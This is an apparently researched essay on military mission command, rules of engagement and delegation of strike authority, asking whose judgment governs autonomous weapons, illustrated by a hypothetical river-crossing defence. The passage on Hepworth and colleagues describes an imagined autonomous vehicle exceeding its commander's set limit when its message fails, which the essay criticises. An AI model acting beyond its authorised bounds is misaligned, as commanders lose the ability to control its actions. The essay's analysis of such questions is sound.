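# Delegated military command and international commitments on human judgment over AI weapons

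## Command, delegation and autonomous weapons

Armed forces divide the decision to use force among many people. A government decides to fight, a general decides where, and someone much lower in rank decides to hit a particular vehicle. Many armies deliberately delegate decisions to the lower ranks, because people there often see more and can act sooner. Governments have spent more than a decade arguing, mostly in UN meetings, about weapons that pick their own targets, and a number of them have promised that humans will keep exercising judgment over such weapons. They seldom specify which humans. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the United States, requires designs that let "commanders and operators", a phrase that covers both generals and corporals, exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

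### Command and responsibility

Military command is the lawful authority that one person holds over others through rank or appointment. Control is the work of keeping forces on course once they are moving: collecting reports, sending instructions and adjusting when something goes wrong. *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's official manual on the subject, stresses that command belongs to an individual rather than a headquarters. When diplomats speak of "human control" over a weapon, they mean a person's control over a machine rather than over forces. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object in *Meaningful Human Command* that this usage presumes a machine under constant micromanagement, and they would rather call for human command.

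According to NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, large forces have a chain of command partly because one person can manage only a limited number of subordinates. The American chain runs from the President down to the lowest private. Each level is an echelon. In most armies a captain or major commands a company of a hundred soldiers or more, a lieutenant colonel commands a battalion of several companies, and a colonel or brigadier commands a brigade of several battalions.

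Superiors delegate authority along this chain by letting subordinates decide certain matters in their place. This leaves fewer decisions waiting at the top and lets subordinates respond faster. But "while commanders can delegate authority, they cannot delegate responsibility," the U.S. Army manual states, and it also tells commanders to work out which decisions they must keep for themselves. Superiors presumably remain responsible because they chose the subordinate, set the task and determined whether the subordinate had the information, people and time to do it properly. If commanders could also delegate the blame, they would have a strong reason to hand the worst decisions to the most junior person available.

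Doctrine is not entirely consistent on this point. The same manual makes commanders "solely responsible" for what their subordinates do, then a few paragraphs later gives subordinates "both responsibility and authority" to carry out the commander's wishes. Hepworth and colleagues state explicitly that mission command delegates responsibility. The sensible reading is that a subordinate who takes on a task becomes responsible to their superior for it, while the superior remains as responsible as before. Criminal liability has its own rules.

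Mission command is a general method of delegation in which the superior states the purpose and limits of a task and the subordinate decides how to carry it out. The subordinate works from the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation is for and how it should end. The idea goes back to Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena in 1806. Reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst, and later Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the staff behind them. Nineteenth-century technology also favoured delegation, because armies now fought over distances and at speeds that no central headquarters could follow. After wars against Denmark, Austria and France, the practice, known in German as *Auftragstaktik*, entered the German drill regulations of 1888. NATO, the United States, Britain,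 Australia, Canada and New Zealand all say they follow it today, though they differ a good deal in how far they practise it.

NATO's definition of mission command combines "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns against reading this to mean that commanders delegate only execution. That reading would make the concept empty, because every army decentralises execution, including Russia's. Under mission command, commanders also delegate decisions.

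Rules of engagement limit this freedom. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for American military lawyers, follows joint doctrine in defining them as directives from a competent military authority that "delineate the circumstances and limitations" under which forces start or continue combat. They can specify when, where and against whom soldiers may use force, and whose approval they need first. Engagement authority, the power to approve an attack on a particular target, belongs to a named post or rank. A captain might hold it for a tank in open country but need a general's approval to attack a building in a town. The full American standing rules are secret, so an outsider cannot simply look up who holds the authority for which targets.

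### Weapons that select targets

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This is the most cited definition, and "engage" here means attack. The definition does not mention AI, and Israel's Harpy drone, one of the older examples, did not need AI in the current sense. From the early 1990s, it could detect an enemy radar by its emissions and destroy it. AI now allows weapons to recognise targets that emit no radio signals, such as a tank under trees. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the V2U, a Russian munition that appeared in February 2025 and can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator.

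The American definitions contrast this with a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but tanks in general and a particular model of tank are not. An operator who sends a drone to attack any tank it finds has therefore left the selection of targets to the drone.

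A decision-support system, which comes earlier in the process, is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans. It does not fire weapons, and it leaves formal approval to a person. Some of this software makes no recommendations. Hepworth and colleagues describe a program that merges sensor feeds into one picture for a commander, which affects the decision only as any other information would. A ranked list of targets can have more influence when an operator has two minutes to act on it, because operators under pressure tend to accept what software proposes without checking it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it can make the approval a formality. The Washington think tank CSIS published *Defining Autonomy* after the White House ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive in June 2026. The paper would treat the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and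 decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. The usual definitions exclude that software as long as a person must approve the attack.

People can be involved in an attack by such machines in three ways. They can approve each attack before it happens. They can supervise, watching while the machine attacks by itself and able to stop it. Or they can authorise attacks in advance, setting what the machine may attack, where and for how long, and take no further part. The academic literature describes a human who approves as "in the loop" and one who supervises as "on the loop". Just Security matches these roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. The match is inexact because a missile that homes in on a column its operator chose counts as semi-autonomous, although nobody approves its final turn.

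A weapon that needs a person's approval for each attack will not attack if the operator looks away or the radio fails. If the person merely supervises, the attack can go ahead in either case, unless the designers made the weapon break off when it loses its link.

The same weapon can be used under more than one of these arrangements. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on every target. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 maintains that a human operator performs the drone's precision strikes, but a 2021 UN report on Libya described attacks on convoys and retreating fighters with no data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the weapon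 had been fully autonomous there, which the manufacturer disputes. Inspecting the drone would not settle the dispute without the orders and settings used in those attacks.

### The river crossing

A hypothetical case shows how these elements combine. A brigade is falling back behind a river at night, and its commander needs the enemy's armour held on the far bank until six in the morning, when a fresh battalion will be in position. The order passes through a battalion to a drone company, whose captain is told to stop armoured vehicles from crossing the river anywhere on the six-kilometre stretch between the road bridge and the ferry village until six, and is left to decide how.

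The company has loitering munitions, small aircraft that carry a warhead, circle over an area and dive on a target. Onboard software recognises tracked armoured vehicles by their shape and heat. The rules of engagement allow attacks on enemy military vehicles along the river, but only the battalion commander can authorise attacks within 500 metres of the village. The captain limits the munitions to at most four attacks on tracked armoured vehicles, within a forty-minute period and inside an area that ends well short of the village. At ten past two a corporal launches six munitions. Twenty-one minutes later one dives on a vehicle at a ford and destroys it.

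A person might be said to have decided on that attack at any of six points.

| Decision point | Who decides | How long before the strike | What that person knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the weapon for service | Senior officials and officers, with engineers and lawyers advising | Years | How the munition behaved in tests; nothing about this river |
| Rules of engagement | Government and high command | Weeks or months | The war, the enemy and the kinds of target that call for care |
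| The order | Brigade and battalion commanders | Hours | The purpose of the defence, the position of their own units, the likely enemy route |
| The settings | The drone company's captain | Under an hour | The latest reports from the bank and the munition's known weaknesses |
| The launch | The corporal, on the captain's word | Twenty-one minutes | What the last surveillance picture showed |
| The chance to abort | The corporal | Seconds | The vehicle itself, on a small screen, if the link holds |

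Decision-support software could provide information at several of these points without adding a seventh, for instance by showing the brigade staff which ford the enemy will probably use.

Suppose the vehicle at the ford was an armoured ambulance on the same tracked chassis as a troop carrier, or one of the brigade's own scout vehicles returning late. The knowledge that would have saved it was split among different people. The people who tested the munition may have known that its software confuses ambulances with carriers. The brigade staff knew that scouts were still out. The captain may or may not have heard about either. The corporal might have made out a red cross with a good enough camera and nothing else to watch, but five other munitions were in the air.

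The order from brigade is the same under all three arrangements, but how much each point counts depends on which one the captain chose. If the munitions need the corporal's approval before every dive, the corporal's last look is a real decision, and the captain's settings only narrow down what reaches the screen. Under supervision, the corporal has only a veto and seconds to use it. Under authorisation in advance, the last row of the table doesn't apply. The closest any human comes to choosing a particular vehicle is the captain's choice of settings before launch, and those describe only a type of vehicle in a box on the map.

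Even a target that a person chose can split up before the weapon arrives. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, which aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the American definition allows the drones to then hunt for the tanks one by one, and doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the choice of the formation. The river company would face the same problem if the corporal had launched at a column on the far bank and the column had split up between three fords.

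Mission command and autonomous weapons both take the decision away from the senior commander, but mission command gives it to a junior officer, whereas an autonomous weapon requires it to be made earlier. Moltke argued for delegation because the officer on the spot knows more. If an autonomous munition hit an ambulance at a ford, a lieutenant there with night binoculars could have seen the ambulance. The lieutenant would also have known why the brigade wanted the bank held, and could have departed from the letter of the order if something unforeseen happened. The munition would have applied settings chosen by a captain. Although the captain was a junior officer close to the fighting, where mission command would place the decision, the captain chose those settings before the ambulance came into view and never saw it.

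A promise of human judgment is compatible with every row of the table. A government could keep it through tests and a legal review years before the weapon is used, or through a corporal ready to press the abort key, though the reviewers and the corporal would know almost none of the same things. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the American phrase is deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. That is a fair point about weapons, but in an army that delegates, the person who exercises the judgment also changes, sometimes from one night to the next. The promise therefore leaves open whose judgment is required and when.

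## How mission command passes decisions downward

The captain at the river chooses how to use the munitions because the brigade works by mission command. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) recommends the method because it leaves decisions to "those best placed to make them". The U.S. Army says that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with them all.

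### From the commander's intent to the captain's decision

The process starts with the commander's intent. The U.S. Army wants commanders to write it themselves, keep it to about a paragraph and deliver it face to face where they can, so that subordinates can ask questions. It states the purpose and the desired end, and often a few key tasks for the whole force. Soldiers two echelons down should be able to remember it without the written order. The river captain should therefore know what the brigade commander wants, as well as what the battalion commander in between has ordered. NATO also wants the intent to say clearly how civilians should be protected, so a captain who has to improvise should already know what the brigade wants for the people in the ferry village.

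A mission order turns the commander's intent into tasks. It gives the subordinate a result to achieve and the necessary troops and supplies, but lets the subordinate choose the method. American regulations of 1905 said that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate", and advised against detailed instructions when the situation might change before the order arrived. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could. Grant asked to see a plan, but promised to leave Sherman "free to execute it" in his own way.

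Short orders work only if the superior and the subordinate read them the same way. Armies try to ensure this through common training and a common vocabulary, and by having subordinates explain their plans back to the superior. The U.S. Army calls the result shared understanding and warns that it is perishable. Officers have to agree on the outcome they are after, even if their solutions differ.

When the plan no longer fits events, subordinates have to act on their own. The U.S. Army calls this disciplined initiative and treats it as a duty. Under the original *Auftragstaktik*, officers were to adapt to what they saw in front of them "even if their decisions violated previous guidance or directives". The current manual keeps a version of that rule, requiring subordinates to use their initiative when their orders no longer make sense, even in a tightly controlled operation. The commander's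 intent and the rules of engagement limit what they may do.

Some of these decisions will be wrong, and superiors have to accept that in advance, or subordinates won't risk deciding. But the U.S. Army still wants the higher commander to identify and reduce risks, including ethical ones, before they reach the subordinate. A brigade commander who knows that ambulances may use the ford should decide beforehand what to do about them, rather than leave the captain to discover them at two in the morning.

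How much freedom a subordinate gets depends on training, trust, legal and ethical ambiguity, and how closely units have to work together. The U.S. Army cites river crossings as a case for tighter control. During the withdrawal, the brigade staff would have dictated which unit used the road bridge and when, and the captain would have gained more freedom once everyone was across. Too much freedom can also cause failures. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his brigades a direction and 48 hours to reach the Suez Canal, and on one occasion a brigade looked on while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed such failures on the lack of a strong controlling hand.

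The captain at the river may decide alone how many munitions to launch and when, how many to keep back for the hours before dawn, and which fords to watch first. The captain also decides whether the corporal must approve every dive, unless a superior has reserved that decision. An attack close to the village still needs the battalion commander's approval, however good the captain's reason.

Suppose that at three o'clock a surveillance drone finds enemy engineers assembling a floating bridge just outside the company's six kilometres. The captain's order does not mention that stretch of river, but its purpose plainly covers the bridge, since tanks that cross there will reach the same brigade. The captain should report the bridge, find out whether a neighbouring unit can deal with it and, if nobody answers in time, attack the bridging vehicles.

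Suppose the brigade's own scouts return late in their armoured vehicles and head for a ford. The order was to stop armoured vehicles from crossing, and read literally it applies to the scouts too. Any competent captain would call off the munitions and let them through. Initiative here means using less force than ordered, and it takes someone who knows why the order was given.

### How well intent travels

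Commanders vary in how well they explain what they want. In one collection of 97 American intent statements, the shortest was 21 words and the longest 484. A brigade commander at the US Army's desert training centre in California wrote a long one that mostly told each unit how to do its job. When one of his battalion commanders later asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, he pointed with some irritation to a single task and explained that another unit would not get through unless the battalion did it properly, which was probably a better statement of intent than the one he had written.

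In an experiment published in 2000, researchers measured how much of a commander's intent reached the captains who led companies in four active-duty US Army battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion, who thought they were practising how to write orders, then had a week to write their own and brief them back to their superior.

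The researchers then wrote two reports of unexpected events for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their own tasks but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, they had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they would expect each captain to do, the captains separately gave their own answers, and the battalion commanders compared the captains' answers with their own.

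Sixteen captains each responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in all. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of these, or 53 per cent, matched their intent. The researchers accepted only 11, or 34 per cent. They rejected three because the captain had misread the situation and matched by luck. They rejected three more because the captain's answer differed substantially from the commander's, although the commander had accepted it as "thinking along the right lines". The researchers' count seems too strict, because mission command requires agreement on the outcome, not identical solutions. Restoring those last three gives 14 of 32, or 44 per cent.

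The researchers found no link between how long a captain had worked for the commander, which ranged from a week to 21 months, and whether their decisions matched. The captains who succeeded went back to the intent statement, worked out where everyone was and planned to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed generally did not refer to the statement. Some stuck to their assigned task although events in a neighbouring unit's area endangered the whole operation, and others waited for more information before acting. In some cases captain and commander meant different things by a term as basic as "delay".

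Sixteen captains are a small sample, and a captain who disagrees with the commander may be right. But these captains had a week to study their orders and were not under fire. An earlier test of 13 battalion command groups in a battle simulator also found that much of the information people needed was lost, with between 17 and 80 per cent getting through, depending on the channel.

Senior officers admit that practice falls short of doctrine. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the U.S. Army's training and doctrine command, said in *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* (2019) that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". Army leaders partly blamed mandatory training, which had left junior leaders little room to lead. The 2019 manual was meant to close the gap between doctrine and practice.

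The gap is wider in an alliance, because each country trains its own officers. Sjøgren and Nilsson (2025) interviewed senior NATO leaders for *Multinational Mission Command* and concluded that most Western armed forces profess the principles but implement them very differently. They recommend plainer language, training in taking sensible risks, and making sure that people read and discuss the doctrine. Sjøgren (2025), in *Entering the war machine*, describes a multinational headquarters whose staff concentrated on processing paperwork, or "feeding the beast", at the expense of creative thinking. Ochs (2020) argues in *Mission Command: An Exploration of its Issues in Multinational Units* that differences in how countries implement mission command affect how junior leaders behave and whether the mission succeeds. Nilsson (2021) surveyed Swedish officers for *Mission Command in a Modern Military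 Context* and found the practice "far from straightforward" even within a single army. Interviews and surveys record what officers think happens, which is weaker evidence than watching them decide, but these findings all support the same conclusion as the experiment.

Technology has also let superiors take decisions back. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American generals could watch live drone video at their headquarters, and some used it to direct individual strikes. The French army has complained of digital tools that "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative", according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*. An army can officially follow mission command and still have a general choosing the target, so its doctrine alone doesn't show who exercised judgment over a particular strike.

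A government also cannot assume that a senior commander's judgment reaches the target just because the commander wrote it down. In the experiment, nearly half of the captains' decisions missed the intent of the commander directly above them, even by the commanders' own count. Where the commander's judgment doesn't carry through, a human subordinate relies on their own, well or badly, and a machine in the same position would need some other way to decide.

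### Whether a machine can be the subordinate

Hepworth and colleagues propose treating capable machines as subordinates under mission command. They argue that direct oversight by an operator defeats the purpose of making a machine autonomous. Under what they call meaningful human command, a person gives the machine an intent, limits and a tolerance for risk, and the machine decides how to proceed. It may also split its task and delegate the parts to other machines. Robots would have an equivalent of rank to show what each is fit to do and where it stands in the flow of information.

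In a fictional example, a ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the middle one, tells it to put concealment before speed and asks it to report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle requests approval, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway because the commander's intent was to save the soldier's life, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives.

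From this story, Hepworth and colleagues revise an assessment that Robert Bunker wrote for the Association of the United States Army in 2020.

| Principle of mission command | Can a machine meet it? Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in the sense of "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
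| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The revised ratings rest on an imaginary vehicle that Hepworth and colleagues designed to behave as their argument requires. The ratings show what a machine would have to be like to serve under mission command, but they are not evidence that such a machine exists. The vehicle's detour is also the least reassuring part of the example when applied to weapons. The vehicle exceeded its commander's limit because the radio failed, and the commander approved afterwards. That would be acceptable for an ambulance, but if the river munitions reasoned in the same way, they might follow a tank out of their area and towards the village.

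The philosopher Kate Devitt, who introduced the term, has a more restrictive idea. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) starts from the problem that people cannot follow systems that act much faster than they think, so slowly that attention drifts, or in large numbers at once. She proposes that commanders do their thinking beforehand and record it in an advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directive in which patients decide what treatment they want when they can no longer speak for themselves.

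Before a deployment, a commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow down a fast system, such as a cyber defence, until they could follow each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol. The resulting directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions it can cope with and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's goals and how much risk they would accept, who is responsible for each function, what to do with a damaged machine and what records to keep. The machine would then compare its sensor data with the situations in the directive and act accordingly. Once back in contact, it would hand over a record of what it had done. The commander who signs the directive would need to know the system in detail, and more senior officers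 would need to understand the main decision points.

Devitt herself points to plenty of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients and doctors did not discuss. Battles are not much more predictable. She answers that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a few functions that can be planned for. A machine under a directive also cannot change its mind or depart from what the commander authorised.

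This last feature separates Devitt's machine from the one that took the detour, and from a subordinate under mission command. John Boyd, the American air force officer who wrote about the speed of decisions in war, described the German idea of a mission as a contract in which the subordinate serves the superior's purpose and gets wide freedom in return. Devitt also wants a contract, but hers must spell out permitted actions in detail because the machine gets no such freedom. Her contract therefore resembles the detailed instructions that the American regulations of 1905 advised against when circumstances might change. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly brought the British to disaster, although the officers there, unlike the machine, could abandon their plan.

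Designers must therefore decide whether a machine may reinterpret its limits. If it may, it can adapt, but its commander cannot be sure what it will do. Fixed limits make it more predictable, but it will carry out its instructions even after they have stopped making sense. For weapons, fixed limits seem safer, because a munition that misses a chance to attack does less harm than one that reinterprets a boundary and crosses it. But the settings are then detailed orders of the old kind, and the arrangement is not really mission command.

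Critics doubt that any machine shares a commander's purpose. The river munitions clearly do not, as they have a target type, an area and a time limit, but no representation of the brigade. More capable systems can work with a purpose stated in ordinary language, which weakens the objection. Yet Hepworth and colleagues concede that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side. Nobody has properly defined what it would mean for the machine to understand. Hepworth and colleagues also imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because its training gave too much weight to familiar data. Soldiers might think it had grown attached to him. A commander could just as easily mistake a weapon's good behaviour in exercises for a grasp of the mission.

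A machine also cannot refuse an order on moral grounds. The U.S. Army expects subordinates' decisions to be "ethically based", and a lieutenant who finds civilians sheltering beside the target can decline to attack. Engineers can build in prohibitions, such as a rule against striking anything marked with a red cross, and a machine will apply them without fear or anger, whereas human soldiers sometimes commit the crimes that such rules forbid. But a prohibition works only in situations that somebody anticipated and that the sensors can recognise, and a person's refusal matters most when a situation is both unforeseen and unrecognisable to the sensors.

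*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out that a court can convict a commander who makes a criminal mistake, but not a robot. Under mission command, both the subordinate and the superior have to answer for what happens. If a machine replaces the subordinate, only the superior and whoever designed and tested the machine are left to answer. Hepworth and colleagues reply that responsibility never disappears, because people make a chain of decisions before any deployment, and they would hold the unit as a whole accountable. That is hard to reconcile with the American principle that command belongs to one person, and it may leave no individual accountable.

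Devitt holds the commander who signs the directive morally responsible only if that person acted freely, had the relevant facts and was capable of the task. A commander given partial information to suit somebody's agenda would not be morally responsible. The U.S. Army holds commanders responsible for their subordinates in any case. Under Devitt's conditions, a badly informed commander could sign for a machine, leaving nobody morally responsible for what it did. The law of war has its own tests, which do not depend on settling the question of moral responsibility.

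Defenders of both proposals can answer that command has never required constant control. Grant did not supervise Sherman's march, and no general has ever directed every soldier's fire. NATO tells commanders to exercise the minimum control that suits the mission and the subordinate's experience, but they remain responsible for what subordinates do. Requiring a permanent link to every weapon would hold machines to a standard that no army applies to its soldiers, and would give the enemy an obvious target for jamming.

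The reply correctly shows that judgment doesn't require direct control. It doesn't show that a machine can replace the subordinate, because superiors could delegate only to someone who knew the purpose, could see what was happening, could refuse and would have to answer for the result. Armies are also supposed to delegate according to proven ability. By that standard, a munition proven able to tell tanks from trucks can be given that task, but the rest of the judgment stays with whoever sent it, in this case the captain at the river.

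### Whether AI moves decisions up or down

AI could also change which human decides. Information used to be hard to move, so it made sense to leave decisions with the people who already had it. Software can now combine reports from drones, satellites and front-line units into one picture and send it to any headquarters. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that senior leaders with such a picture will want to manage every action. They often have good reasons. A brigade staff that can see the late scouts and the neighbouring battalion on one screen may prevent an accident that a captain with a narrower view would cause. NATO doctrine itself warns that independent action without full awareness of the situation can lead to friendly fire.

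Others expect AI to push decisions down to the units in contact with the enemy. Centralised control needs working radio links and time, and an enemy will try to deny both. A lieutenant whose own equipment can identify targets doesn't have to wait for an analyst at division. Hepworth and colleagues think the growing volume of data already favours decentralised command. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* says that the more likely superiors are to lose contact with their units, the greater their duty to make their intent clear beforehand.

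Similar predictions have failed before. In the 1990s, one author predicted that mission command "will have died with the last non-digital company command". Company commanders have since adopted digital systems, and NATO has made mission command its guiding philosophy. But doctrine is a poor measure of who makes decisions, as the example of the generals with drone video showed, and some centralisation may have happened without a change in doctrine.

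*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that AI will both centralize and decentralize command. Large central systems would help senior headquarters combine intelligence and plan campaigns, while small ones on vehicles and drones would let front-line units act by themselves. Commanders would shift authority up or down as an operation developed. This seems more plausible than either prediction alone, though so far it is a model rather than a finding. It also assumes that senior officers who have taken authority back will return it once the crisis has passed, and the record on that is not encouraging.

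Junior officers may keep their authority but have less influence over decisions. The same paper expects automation bias among young leaders, especially under time pressure. A captain would still approve each attack, but the people who chose and configured the software for the whole army would influence the decision more than they do now.

The brigade at the river might go through several of these arrangements in one night. While the link holds, brigade headquarters receives the munitions' video, and the brigade commander insists on approving each attack personally. At half past two the enemy starts jamming. If the brigade commander foresaw this, authority passes back to the captain, who can still reach the launch team by field telephone but can no longer see the video. For munitions already in the air, the last human decision was the captain's choice of settings before launch. Two tanks could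 then be destroyed ten minutes apart, by the same type of munition and under the same order, one on the brigade commander's judgment and the other on the captain's.

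## How rules of engagement assign the authority to strike

When jamming cut brigade headquarters off from the river, the captain could approve attacks only because the brigade commander had arranged it beforehand. Armies make such arrangements mainly in their rules of engagement. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes these rules from the orders that give a unit its task. Four officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote it for any country to use, because officers from different countries could rarely show each other their real rules.

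### From government policy to a pocket card

Governments base rules of engagement on what they want to achieve in the fighting and what they want to avoid. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* contrasts two wars. A government helping another state against insurgents may restrict certain munitions to particular places and threats. Against an equally strong army, the same government may let fairly junior commanders use those munitions without asking for approval. The enemy's behaviour also influences the rules. Rules of engagement often forbid attacks that the law of war would allow, but they cannot authorise unlawful ones.

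The United States' standing rules for its forces abroad date from 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) released them in heavily redacted form. The rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted or reserved it. Commanders adapt the rules to an operation with supplemental measures, which are numbered permissions and limits. Measures 001 to 099 need the defense secretary's approval. The heads of the combatant commands, four-star officers who each run operations in a region such as the Middle East, can approve measures 100 to 199 unless the secretary withholds them. Any subordinate commander can use measures numbered 200 and above unless a superior has taken them away.

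Censors blacked out nearly all the measures but left a few sample messages readable. In one, the commander of a task force facing local crime asks the combatant commander for permission to use pepper spray to protect people and buildings. The authority a weapon requires therefore doesn't always depend on how deadly it is. Pepper spray is a riot control agent, and treaties restrict the use of such agents in war.

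Under the handbook by Cole and colleagues, commanders must assume that they have no authority beyond self-defence for an action that the rules of engagement do not mention, whereas an American commander would be free to take it.

Under the handbook's procedure, a commander who needs more authority sends a formal request, and a higher authority answers with an authorisation. A rule can also be "retained", meaning that it is listed but has no effect until a named commander releases it. The release may cover a single attack or a whole area for a week. Subordinate commanders may tighten the rules they receive but may not loosen them. An American commander who tightens rules that the defense secretary approved must tell the secretary as soon as practicable.

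Mark Martins, a retired brigadier general and military lawyer whom Just Security quotes, counted as many as nine levels of command that may add detail to the American standing rules. Each level's rules must stay within the limits set by the level above. Headquarters above brigade write a classified appendix to their operations order, while individual soldiers get a card that is short enough to memorise and does not explain the reasons for the rules.

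Much of the delegation happens during planning. When American staffs compare possible plans, they have to identify any authority that a higher headquarters normally keeps but that a plan requires at a lower level. Operations officers lead this work, with help from military lawyers. If the brigade's plan for the river depended on quick attacks near the ferry village, the staff should have noticed that only the battalion commander could approve them, and asked for a change before the captain needed one.

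### Attacks that need no approval

Units keep the authority to defend themselves. Under the American standing rules, a unit commander has an "inherent right and obligation" to respond to a hostile act or to demonstrated hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent attack. Militaries around the world recognise a similar right (Trumbull 2013, *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*), although Cole and colleagues note that some countries let superiors limit it.

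Soldiers need some other authority to attack an enemy who poses no immediate threat. Usually a senior authority has declared the enemy force hostile, and they may then attack its members without waiting for them to do anything. The tanks at the ford belonged to such a force, so the captain could attack them on sight anywhere outside the restricted zone around the village.

Self-defence is often hard to distinguish from attack. The American rules let people at any level judge whether an attack is imminent, and state that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Self-defence also includes pursuing attackers who remain a threat. CENTCOM's *Coalition strike results in possible civilian casualties* (2016) reports that on 29 December 2016 a coalition aircraft in Mosul hit a van carrying Islamic State fighters who had fired a recoilless rifle, loaded it into the van and driven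 off. An officer could describe that strike as self-defence, as pursuit or as an ordinary attack on a hostile force, and the description could affect whose approval the strike needed.

A headquarters can also widen a local commander's authority by broadening the definition of a threat. The Department of Defense's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, which governs action against drones around military sites in the United States, counts unauthorised surveillance as a threat. A base commander can therefore act against a drone that only takes pictures, with the same equipment as before.

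### Identifying the target and estimating the harm

Attacks that do need approval fall into two broad types, planned and dynamic. In planned targeting, staffs choose a target days or weeks ahead, which leaves time to study it, match a weapon to it, put it on a list and consult a general. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear too late for this process, such as a militant leader driving down an open road. Most arguments about delegation concern dynamic targets, because they may be gone before the general answers.

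Whoever approves an attack needs positive identification of the target, which American forces usually understand as reasonable certainty that it is a legitimate target. Rules of engagement can specify how to identify it. One model rule from Cole and colleagues requires identification "by visual means", which includes binoculars and periscopes. Another adds a choice of further evidence, such as thermal imaging, intercepted signals or a vehicle's track and behaviour.

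A commander can authorise a mistaken strike even when several sources support it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have helped, though he would still leave the decision to a person. Because his sources agreed, a superior who received the same reports by radio would probably have approved the shot too.

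The approver also needs an estimate of the harm to civilians. French doctrine calls for one before force is used (CICDE, the French forces' doctrine centre, 2014). The most detailed public account of the American method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The Pentagon has since replaced it, but it applied during the fighting in Mosul. An analyst works through up to five levels, first checking whether anything civilian lies within the radius where the chosen weapon could do damage. If something does, the analyst looks for ways to reduce the effect. For example, a delayed fuse can let the bomb bury itself before it explodes, and moving the aim point can keep a house out of range.

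If these measures are not enough, the fifth level produces an estimate of casualties, based largely on tables of how many people occupy each kind of building by day and night. Some inputs are rough. When analysts cannot observe who uses a group of tents, they apply the population density of poor rural housing. The Joint Chiefs warn that the estimates are "perishable" and should not be mistaken for ground truth.

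Rules of engagement set a threshold for estimated civilian casualties, formally called the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value. If the estimate for a strike exceeded it, the strike was classed as "5-High" and reviewed as a sensitive target. The strike commander then had to appeal to a higher authority, which Defense Daily lists as the head of the air operations centre, the combatant commander, the defense secretary or the president. American doctrine dropped the cutoff value in 2018, but commanders can still reserve the authority to approve strikes based on the harm they expect.

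A threshold of this kind determines who may approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. The law forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A strike expected to kill one civilian could fail that test if the target had trivial military value. The model checklist in the Sanremo handbook treats authority and excessive harm separately. It lists the attacker's authority under the rules of engagement first, covers excessive harm much later, and ends with a duty to reassess if circumstances change.

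### A rocket launcher at a farmhouse

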